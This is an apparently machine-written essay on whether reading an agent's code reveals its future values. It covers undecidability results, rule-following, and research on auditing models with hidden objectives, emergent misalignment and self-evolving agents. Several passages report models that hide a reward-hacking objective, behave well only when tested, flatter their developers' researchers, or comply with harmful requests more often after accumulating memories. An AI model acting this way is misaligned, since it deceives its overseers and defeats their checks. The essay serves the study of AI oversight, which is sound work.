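# Whether an Agent's Code Settles Its Future Values

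## Reading an agent's values from its code

A computer program's code is a complete description of it, so anyone who has the code can study the program from the inside, which nobody can do with a person. When the program is an agent, something that chooses actions to bring about certain outcomes, its code therefore looks like the best possible guide to its values. Computer science, game theory and the philosophy of language are all relevant to how good a guide it is, especially for situations that nobody has encountered yet.

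Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied programs that read one another's code, largely because this could create trust when promises alone cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reviews this work among the ways artificial agents might come to rely on one another, and notes that it has yet to find practical applications.

### A negotiation over the far future

The question matters most when agents strike a bargain whose results will last. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values who compete for power may each do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for everything. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to dividing up galaxies. Suppose most people want a future that common sense would call good, while a small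 group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get nearly all it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could supply the iron-clad contracts such a deal needs.

They also describe how threats could spoil it. Someone who doesn't care about animals can extort resources from someone who does by threatening to mistreat many of them. On moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. The bargainers therefore have a strong reason to ask what others value before agreeing to bargain with them. Some values, such as delight in cruelty, may be so abhorrent to the other bargainers that they refuse any division of the future that leaves room for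 those values. One party, an artificial agent, might respond to this worry by publishing all of its code.

An agent's *value system* is whatever in it determines how it ranks outcomes or actions across all the situations it may meet. The value system need not be written down in a file; in a neural network, it may be spread across billions of numbers. The agent's *code* is its complete finite description at one moment, including its program text, learned weights (the numbers set by training) and stored memory. *Inspection* is any finite examination of the code, by reading, proof or analysis of its internals, as opposed to watching behaviour alone.

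Many of the properties an inspector hopes to find are *dispositions*, which are defined by what a thing would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an agent may be disposed to cheat its partners under a temptation it never encounters. An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects, states and properties it uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology includes pieces, squares and moves, but not weather. A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do, exact enough that someone can check the program against it. "Never open the safe" is too vague to be a specification. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes it exact by letting one particular machine operation stand for opening the safe and forbidding every program that ever performs it.

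### Why code is better evidence than words or conduct

A party whose values would shut it out of the deal has the most to gain from misdescribing them and very little to lose by lying. People have always had this problem with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that they can read each other's intentions only in part, from signs such as a face or tone of voice, and that when more is at stake they pay for contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments believable.

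An agent's conduct is better evidence of its values than what it says, but any record of conduct is finite. Suppose one agent always gives everybody an equal say, while another does so only until it controls more than half of the resources in its region, and from then on counts only its own vote. If every test takes place before either agent controls that much, both will pass with the same record. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this problem. A hypothesis θ about an agent's values fixes how the agent would act after every possible history of interaction, whereas a testing regime reveals only a finite set of histories. If two hypotheses θ and θ′ assign the same probability to every body of data that the regime could produce, so that P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for all D, then no rule based on observed behaviour can tell them apart, however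 differently the agents would act elsewhere. The theorem applies this to agents that can detect signs of being tested and adapt to them. A clean record then places the agent in a class of candidates, some of which behave well only during testing. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it makes precise what a clean record cannot rule out.

Access to the code removes this obstacle. The second agent must contain something that detects its share of the resources and changes its behavior, and an inspector can look for it. The inspector can still observe behavior too, by running copies of the agent in as many simulated situations as they like. Inspection can also yield proofs, which cover cases that nobody has run. For example, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that cooperate only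 once they have proved, from the other program's code, that it will cooperate too.

In practice, inspectors must be sure that the code they are shown is the code the agent runs, and they must be able to understand it. *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, suggests that the first condition is hard to verify for an existing AI, much harder than watching a new one being built. For the sake of argument, we can assume that the code is authentic and complete and that the inspectors are as skilled and patient as we like. Any questions they still cannot settle are then not due to secrecy.

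### The equal-say agent

Suppose the agent in the negotiation holds the value that *every person has an equal say*. When the others inspect its code, all the persons it knows of are human beings, each with one body and one continuous life, and it applies its value by keeping a register with one vote for each. The others approve and admit it. Much later the agent meets minds that can copy themselves, merge with one another and pause for decades. A community of 1,000 of them rejects a proposal by 600 votes to 400. One member of the minority then makes 300 copies of itself, all of whom share its opinion, and in a second vote the proposal passes by 700 to 600. It is not obvious whether everyone has now had an equal say or one person has had 301 votes. The agent must also decide whether two members who merge have two votes or one, and whether a member who pauses for fifty years keeps its vote.

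Schwitzgebel (2026) raises these puzzles in *Strange Intelligence*. He points out that frameworks of individual rights require "stable, countable individual persons", and asks what happens to them when minds can divide and merge at will. In an excerpt from the draft, posted as *New in Draft*, a rich AI person makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. He thinks that making each duplicate wait seven years to vote could still end in political chaos after a few election cycles, and that a limit of one division a year would still allow a thousandfold increase in a decade. He also asks whether a mind that runs at a tenth of human speed should have a tenth of a vote. He is asking how human institutions should treat such minds, assuming they are conscious, but the same cases raise many questions that the equal-say agent's inspectors never had reason to ask.

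In the same negotiation, the agent promises to send no spacecraft past a stated distance for 100 years. This is a *bounded commitment*, a promise in fixed terms about listed actions, over a stated range of situations and a stated time. Equal say, by contrast, is an *open-ended value*, which has to cover every situation, including ones nobody can yet describe. Großmann (2026) draws a similar distinction in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He accepts that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can reliably guarantee their alignment with human values under open-ended conditions.

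### Four claims about what the code leaves open

Someone who has read all of the equal-say agent's code may still be unable to say how its value applies to the 300 copies. There are at least four possible explanations, and they are easy to confuse because each would leave the reader unable to answer.

1. *Experience*: the answer depends on experience that the agent has not had.
2. *Undecidability*: the answer is fixed, but no general method finds it.
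3. *Ontology*: the terms of the value do not carry over to a new ontology.
4. *Correctness*: the agent's output is fixed, but nothing in the code determines whether that output applies the value correctly.

If an agent learns from experience, its code may not specify how to treat copies, only how to form a view about them. After a century among copies that think and vote in lockstep, the agent might come to treat them as a single person. The same code might lead it to give each copy a vote if the copies quarreled and went their separate ways. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the designers of robots for open-ended learning as being in this position, since they do not know at design time what their robots will learn or how the robots will act on it.

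Experience can also matter in a milder way, when the value stays the same but the facts change. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. Whether the help accords with human values thus depends on facts that, he writes, "may be unknown, or not even exist yet".

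Undecidability does not depend on learning. If an agent is frozen and its inputs are fully specified, its code determines everything it will do, apart from chance. Yet no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform a given action. Pérez-Acle offers a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The safe stays closed if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. This one hard case does not establish undecidability, which applies to a whole type of question. If someone proved the conjecture tomorrow, we would know that this program never opens the safe, but there would still be no method for all programs. Pérez-Acle calls the remaining obstruction "computational, not informational" because his inspector knows the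 rule, may read the code and may take unlimited time.

The trouble with the 300 copies may instead lie in the word "person". When the inspectors read the code, everything the agent classed as a person was a body, a stream of memories and a holder of one vote, so no one had to decide which of these the value was about. Among minds that copy themselves, the three no longer coincide. An agent that revises its ontology to describe such minds may end up with concepts for processes, stored states and shared memories, but none that matches the old word. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that advanced AI could preserve values for millions of years, regards this as an especially difficult kind of goal drift: most goals rest on other concepts, and if the meaning of those concepts shifts, it is unclear what happens to the goals. There may not even be a correct number of persons for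 the agent to discover. According to *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, it is at best a contingent fact about people as they happen to exist on Earth that persons come in separate units.

Even if none of the other problems arose, inspectors would still have to determine whether the agent's behavior was correct. Suppose they have worked out that the agent, when confronted with the copies, will give each of them a vote. They can still disagree about whether this is what "every person has an equal say" required or a mistake in applying it. Knowing more about the agent's dispositions will not settle the dispute, because a faulty calculator is also disposed to give the answers it gives. Judging the calculator faulty requires a standard for correct answers. The negotiators may have a specification that provides such a standard for a register of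 human voters, but they wrote nothing about copies.

### Indeterminate or merely unknown

A question is *indeterminate* when it has no settled answer yet, and merely unknown when it has an answer that is hard to find. An imagined reader who has the code and unlimited powers of calculation, enough to follow even an endless computation through, helps to tell the two apart. This reader could see whether the safe ever opens, so that question has a definite answer even if it is undecidable. Undecidability limits only what finite inspectors can find out by a general method.

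The same reader cannot report a learning agent's verdict on copies. The code fixes which verdict the agent would reach after each possible history, but it doesn't contain the history itself, so the verdict is determined only once the history is added. Even if the future course of the world is already settled, and the verdict with it, the reader would need facts from outside the agent to work out that verdict.

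Histories do not help with ontology or correctness. A reader can have every output the agent will ever produce and still not know how many persons were voting or whether the outputs honoured the value. As stated, the claims about ontology and correctness are both claims of indeterminacy, and both can be challenged. Someone may hold that "person" either covered the copies or excluded them all along, even before anyone had thought of such things, and that the agent only has to find out which. The ontology claim would then be about ignorance, not indeterminacy.

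The sceptic in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein takes the hardest line on correctness. She asks what fact makes it true that a person meant addition by "plus", rather than a function that matches addition on every sum the person has done so far and differs from it afterwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, she grants the person faultless reasoning and access to every potentially relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. If they still cannot produce the fact, she concludes, there is none. A more moderate view would place the standard of correctness outside the agent, in what its designers intended or in how a community uses the word. The question would then have an answer, but the code alone would not contain it.

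It matters to the negotiators whether the agent's future values are settled but unknown to them, or not yet settled. If the values are settled, the negotiators can ask for more time, better tools or a simpler agent whose behavior someone can prove. If not, studying the code further will not help. They must either settle the question themselves, for instance by limiting what the agent may learn or by agreeing now on who will later rule on copies, or make a bargain that does not depend on the answer.

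## What the code leaves to later experience and learning

How a learning agent will one day treat copies depends partly on what it experiences before then. A simple model shows how much of the answer its code supplies. At each step the agent receives an observation and then acts, where an observation is anything that reaches it from outside, such as a message, a sensor reading or a reward. The observations it has received so far make up its *history*. The agent is then a function F that assigns an action to every possible history:

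F(o<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>2</sub>, …, o<sub>n</sub>) = a<sub>n</sub>

We do not need to record the agent's past actions separately in the history, because the code and the earlier observations determine them. If the agent uses randomness, we can count each random draw as another observation.

The code fixes all of F but not which history occurs. When the others inspect the equal-say agent's code, F already contains both of the agent's possible verdicts on copies, one after a century of lockstep and the other after a century of quarrels.

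F is also far too large to read entry by entry. Twenty yes-or-no observations allow 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 different histories, and an inspector could run the agent through every one. Three hundred such observations carry no more information than about 37 characters of ordinary computer text, but they allow 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, different histories. That is billions of times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

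When the agent learns, its code changes, because its stored memory changes and perhaps its weights do too. Let C be the code that the negotiators inspect and C<sub>h</sub> the code after history h. Whatever the later agent does after some further history k is what F already assigned to h followed by k. Learning therefore moves the agent along one path through F and never outside it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write out the learning step for agents built on language models:

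θ<sub>i+1</sub> = f(θ<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>)

θ<sub>i</sub> stands for everything in the agent that can change (its language model, memory, tools and workflow), τ<sub>i</sub> for the record of a task and r<sub>i</sub> for the feedback on it. Someone who has the starting state and the rule f can work out what state the agent would reach after any series of tasks and feedback.

### The determinist objection

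If code and inputs together fix every action, a determinist would say that nothing about the agent's future values is open. If the agent would come to treat copies as one person after a century of lockstep, that disposition is already in its code today. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees may run the heating a lot in one winter and hardly at all in another, but its setting is fixed before the weather arrives. A value system covers every situation the agent may meet, and the agent's past is part of its situation. On this view, the value system is F, which was complete when the inspectors read the code. They lack only a forecast of the agent's experiences, and if the universe is deterministic, those are already fixed too.

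The code does not contain the agent's future inputs, even if the universe is deterministic. Much of the agent's history will come from other agents, including the negotiators, and studying this agent's code does not show what those others will do. Publishing the code also lets anyone use it to search for a history that would lead the agent to values they like, and then try to bring that history about.

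The thermostat is also a misleading comparison because the weather never changes its setting, so what someone learns by reading "20 degrees" will hold every winter. The equal-say agent's inspectors found in C a register with one vote for each human being, but learning may rewrite the register or the procedure that consults it, so C<sub>h</sub> need not contain either. To show that their finding will still hold later, the inspectors would have to show that no history removes the register. That is a claim about all of F, and it is much harder to establish than what one part of the code does today.

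To tell these two kinds of dependence on experience apart, we can give agents with two different histories, g and h, the same new case x, described so fully that neither agent knows anything relevant that the other doesn't. If F(g, x) differs from F(h, x), the histories changed how the agent ranks things as well as what it knows. Two thermostats set to 20 degrees will both turn on the heating at 18 degrees, whatever winters they have been through. But two versions of the equal-say agent may count the votes of the same new community differently if one has lived among copies that act in lockstep and the other among copies that quarrel. It is hard to make the agents' relevant knowledge exactly equal, since a century among copies is itself evidence about what copies are like, but experiments can approximate this.

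Much of the determinist's objection is correct. The agent's code is complete, and together with the agent's history it determines what the agent chooses. Inspectors can also study how the agent learns, and sometimes they can prove things that hold whatever its history. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) is mostly about why a correct understanding of a growing mind may stop being correct, but it gives some examples of what we can predict about a mind as it changes. We can't say how Garry Kasparov's view of a chess position will develop as he thinks, but we can guess that he will win. And an observer can prove, with some caveats, that a reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule from rich enough starting assumptions will probably end up with correct beliefs.

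In both examples, the standard of success stays the same while everything else changes. If experience influences the agent's values as much as the code does, it may change the standard too. The determinist is wrong to infer, from the code fixing F, that anyone who has read the code knows what the agent will value. She can call F the value system, but the negotiators must then decide whether to admit an agent whose value system has some branches they would welcome and perhaps others they would find abhorrent, and they have no general method for finding out which branches it has.

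### Values in a file or throughout a mind

How far experience can change an agent's values depends on where in the agent they are. Suppose an agent keeps its ultimate goals in a separate file that it consults for every decision, and its learning process can alter everything except this file. Inspectors can then read the values directly. The agent can preserve the file for as long as the hardware works by storing many copies and using error-correcting codes, which detect and repair corrupted data. The determinist is right about this agent, as about the thermostat, because new experience will change its beliefs and skills, and so its plans, but not how it ranks outcomes.

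Other minds may have values that consist of many heuristics, memories and habits of attention, which change whenever the mind learns. No one could back up these values without saving the entire mind, and restoring that copy would erase whatever the mind had learned since.

Human values seem to depend partly on learned perceptions and skills. In *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay from November 2025, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of friendship. Part of being someone's friend is noticing them in the street more readily than one would notice an acquaintance. If the two have drifted apart, this habit can repair the friendship, because seeing the friend revives the caring. Skills can help in a similar way, since an activity that goes better with the friend makes one want the friend there. Benson-Tilsen asks what would remain if someone lost all these "mere models" of the friend and kept only a feeling of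 warmth. He suspects that the feeling might soon fade, with nothing to draw the person back into the old ways of being together. What looks to an inspector like ordinary perception or skill may therefore be part of a value, and an update meant only to improve an agent's eyesight could change what it cares about.

Benson-Tilsen claims only that human values are *presently* spread out in this way, and he concedes that this may be a quirk of how humans came about. He answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values apart from its abilities. Even people can partly separate a value from the rest of the mind, for example by writing down that someone is a good friend and keeping the note somewhere they trust. But separation may be inefficient. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive*, which discusses an essay by Beren, treats complete separation of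 goals from intelligence as one end of a trade-off, because full generality takes far more resources than specialisation. An agent that has to compete for resources might not have enough to keep its values completely separate.

When an agent's value concerns a procedure, reading its code also doesn't show which outcomes it will favour. Benson-Tilsen's example is the value of parliamentary government, which requires that a parliament decide budgets and laws, even in situations very unlike any so far, but doesn't favour any particular budget or law. To know the results in advance, one might have to simulate the debates. The value "every person has an equal say" is similar. An agent could keep it unchanged for a million years, and the outcomes it favoured would still depend on what the voters had come to want. People reading the code may be quite happy with that, since the point of the value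 is to give people a say.

### What auditors recover from today's models

A large language model has no file listing its values, so anyone who wants to know its dispositions must look for them in its weights or behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks's group trained a model towards reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective.

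AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone.

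Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations helped the investigator with some target models. When the targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it slightly. In the most successful method, a second model wrote many different openings for the target to continue. This method needed no access to the target's activations, and an investigator using it succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

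*Pando* (2026) may explain such disappointing results. It found that internal access helps only when a tool's output isolates the features that matter to the model's decisions. Success also depends on how researchers made the test model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent without internal access did better on models that put their planted bias into words more often (a correlation of 0.79).

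These difficulties all concern dispositions that were already in the weights when the auditors looked, and better tools or more patient inspectors could overcome them. One of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this behaviour, even though the condition that triggers it was in the weights. The weights do not yet contain a disposition that a model will acquire next year, although they may contain some sign that the model is susceptible to it.

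### Narrow training and broad change

*Emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a broad change in a language model's conduct after training on a narrow topic. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that training on 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. One explanation is that the model treats the insecure code as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author on every subject.

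Before training, the model that Nadaf used, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so an inspection then would have correctly found it well behaved. Nadaf ran the same answers through this untouched model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful, and recorded how its internal activations differed. Across four unrelated topics, much of the difference lay along the same few directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a later course of narrow training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the untouched model, without any training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

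This partly supports the determinist, because the branch of F on which the model becomes misaligned had a counterpart in the weights before the model took that branch, and a skilled inspector could have reported the danger. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. An inspector could not learn from either result whether anyone will train the model on bad data. Nadaf's result also comes from a single model, and the removal that prevented broad misalignment also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to instil.

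The evidence is mixed on whether a disposition can be separated from the rest of a model. Nadaf's directions are few and an inspector can find them, but three attempts to edit the bad disposition out of the weights after training all failed. After one edit, the direction that carried the disposition reappeared almost entirely inside the space the edit had cleared. All three edits worked in a similar way, so another method might still succeed.

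Knowledge of a model's internals can keep some of its use after further training changes the model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the changed model along an honesty direction they had extracted from the original, which lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

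Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model of the same size alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of harmful advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and harmful advice could misalign the model again. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a second round of training, this time on aligned data, usually left little misalignment, whatever data had caused it.

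What looks like a change of values may often be closer to a change of manner. That would not reassure the negotiators much, because if a model's conduct can depend on the length of the answers in its training data, it depends on details that no one can find in the earlier code.

In all these experiments the researchers did the training. A party to the bargain could deal with that danger by promising that nobody will retrain its agent. If the agent learns from its own work, the party could not make the same promise without giving up that learning.

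### Change through memory and self-training

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent of this kind, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it distilled from them. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to treat the memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%. The weights stayed the same throughout, but stored memory is part of an agent's code, so three rounds of ordinary work had changed the code and made the earlier inspection out of date.

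Self-training changes the weights as well. Shao and colleagues tested several models that generate their own training problems, and all became less safe. In two such models, which they followed over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Memory can change an agent's behavior more abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved consistently until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then come to associate refunds with high ratings. Inspectors who checked the agent at round 50 would have missed the collapse, and a customer who understood how it learned could have caused the collapse on purpose.

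Even entirely harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from benign tasks on websites or in simulated households. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37.0% to 50.0%. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, they ran a variant in which the agent kept learning as it worked. GPT-4o's rate was 51.0% with its memories, but only 38.0% with extra instructions of the same length instead. They attribute the increase to the fact that a record of completed tasks shows an agent how to proceed but never when to refrain. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold up better.

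Whatever determines an agent's rankings is part of its value system. When the weights stay the same and only the memory differs, the memory must account for any difference in rankings. This applies even though these agents may only have got used to finishing things, and one can argue about whether their values changed.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, come closest to testing agents with different histories on the same case. They saved an agent's memory at several points, put the same questions to each saved version without letting it store anything new, and compared its answers with those of an agent that had no memory. The more past interactions the memory held, the more often the agent did something unsafe that the agent without memory did not. In one example, an assistant in a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question about medication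 with details from another patient's records. The test is imperfect because the memory supplied the leaked information as well as any readiness to leak it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the safety of such an agent changes over time, so testing it at a single point can't capture it.

When they shuffled the order of the interactions, they also concluded that the accumulated content mattered much more than the order. Inspectors would have far fewer futures to consider if they could prove that an agent ignores most of the detail in its history. For example, if an agent's conduct depended only on how many of its 300 yes-or-no observations were "yes", there would be 301 cases to check instead of about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. But nobody has shown that real agents are anywhere near that simple, and the refund incident suggests that one event can matter a great deal.

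Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examines what the agent has just retrieved from memory and predicts whether its next response will be unsafe. On questions held back for testing, it caught at least 97% of the unsafe responses. Inspectors who examine an agent again later, along with its history, can therefore answer questions that the original code left open. That may be good enough in an office. But negotiators dividing up galaxies would have to repeat the inspection before every irreversible step, and an agent that already controls its share may have no reason to let them.

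## Why there is no general test for what a program will do

Suppose the negotiators knew in advance everything the agent would ever experience, so that its code settled all its future conduct. Even then, no program could correctly work out, for every possible agent, whether the agent's code will ever lead it to break its word. The proof starts from the halting problem, which grew out of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

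A program *halts* if it eventually finishes running. A program that prints a greeting halts at once, while one that only repeats the same instruction never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still running after a year might finish the next day or run forever.

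Suppose a checker, H, always predicts correctly whether a program halts. We can write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D halts, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D never halts, D stops. Either way, H is wrong about D. The same method works against any proposed checker, so no checker is right about every program.

### From halting to conduct

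In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on how a program behaves, not on how it is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. For example, there is no general method for finding out whether a program will ever strike a living person off a voting register, because that is a fact about its behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

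Given any program M, we can build an agent T by pasting M's code into a template. T first runs M in a sealed simulation, where M can't affect the outside world. If M finishes, T then strikes a voter off the register. If M runs forever, T never strikes anyone off. T therefore misbehaves if and only if M halts. If a checker could always tell from an agent's code whether the agent will misbehave, we could use it on T to find out whether M halts. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no program can be a perfect checker of conduct.

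The argument works for other kinds of conduct too. If doing nothing counts as misconduct, we can have T behave well once M halts. T doesn't have to look suspicious either. It could run honest elections for centuries, carry out one step of M after each, and start cheating only when M halts.

If T is going to cheat, an inspector who runs it for long enough will eventually see it happen. But no amount of running T can establish that it will never cheat, so the inspector needs a proof for that.

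### A program that defeats its checker

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Turing's trick to a claimed test for aligned AI. The paper assumes that someone has already written the right values into a judge, a program that receives an AI model's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. The claimed test is a verifier V, which reads the code of any model and of the judge and returns True if the judge would approve of the model's output on every input.

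The proof against this verifier uses a model M′ that contains a copy of V. M′ behaves like an ordinary, acceptable model on most inputs, but on at least one input it runs V on its own code, which it can get by copying the part of the computer's memory where that code is stored. V is wrong whichever answer it returns, because M′ produces an output that the judge rejects if V returns True, and only outputs that the judge accepts if V returns False.

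Refusing to admit agents that contain the checker would not solve the negotiators' problem. They might not recognise a disguised copy of the checker, because there is no general test for whether two programs do the same thing. The rule also wouldn't exclude the agent T in the proof of Rice's theorem, which doesn't contain the checker. Self-reference is also sometimes useful. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, helps some programs that read each other's code to cooperate.

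### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues' result concerns a test for *arbitrary* models, and they do not conclude from it that safe AI is impossible. They recommend building models that can be proved acceptable from the start. Designers would begin with a finite set of components proved acceptable and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve this property. They could then build infinitely many systems, all of them acceptable.

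The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always halts. If its input is L bits long, the judge can in principle examine the output for each of the 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. It takes much less computation to run the judge on each output as the network produces it and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one, though the hard part is then writing the judge.

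Loops can undo these guarantees. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which may have no cap. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function with a penalty that grows the longer it runs, so that stopping eventually becomes worth more than any reward. The counter is safer because the penalty works only if the agent actually maximises its utility function.

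Even for programs that always halt, there is no general test for misbehavior. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, runs another program M for n steps, and misbehaves exactly when M has halted by then. It finishes on every input, but it misbehaves on some input if and only if M halts. A perfect checker for programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem. The neural network in the example can be checked because it always halts and its input has a fixed length. A step counter on the whole agent also limits the input, since an agent that stops after a known number of steps can read only a limited amount.

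Even then, the counter only makes the question decidable. Melo and colleagues point out that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. They compare the counter to mortality. This is a problem for an agent meant to look after a galaxy, because it could keep a promise about the next 100 years but could not apply an open-ended value forever.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If it receives no further input and uses no randomness, then after at most 2<sup>n</sup> steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same cycle forever. An inspector can therefore learn everything it will do by running it for long enough.

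This objection is correct in principle, and it holds even against the self-referential program. Checking a machine with one gibibyte (GiB) of memory takes roughly another gibibyte for a counter, so a program confined to one gibibyte has no room to run the checker.

This can take too long to be practical. The machine's one GiB of memory is 8,589,934,592 bits, so it has 2<sup>8,589,934,592</sup> possible states, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. A computer that took 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about two weeks to go through the 2<sup>80</sup> states of a machine with only 80 bits of memory, enough to store ten characters of ordinary text.

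Melo and colleagues reply to the objection that checking any computer takes a much larger one, which then needs a still larger one to check it. That claim overstates how much memory the checker needs in the simple case of a machine without inputs. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that designers cap an agent's running time at something like 2<sup>80</sup> steps rather than rely on the hardware's finite memory, since even a megabit allows 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states.

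In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting attention to finite machines does not make verification possible, even in principle. He accepts that a checker could exhaustively examine one fixed, finite machine, but he thinks a guarantee for a general AI must hold on every finite machine it might run on. For that case he invokes Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. The theorem holds because a finite structure can encode the complete record of a program that runs and halts. The statement "this is not a record of program M halting" is true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts, so a procedure that listed all such truths would again solve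 the halting problem.

He replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves the difficulty from the single machine to the collection of all such machines. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what guarantee the negotiators want. If they can hold the agent to a stated amount of memory, it has only finitely many possible configurations, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply. But an agent that settles a galaxy might keep building more memory. In that case no general test covers all such agents, although someone may still find a proof for one particular design.

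Gumbau Mezquita adds that even a single finite machine can be too hard to check. He holds that some specifications take exponential time to check if P ≠ PSPACE, a standard conjecture that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory take more than a modest amount of time. This is slightly stronger than what the conjecture implies. The conjecture rules out only methods whose running time grows as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's size, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

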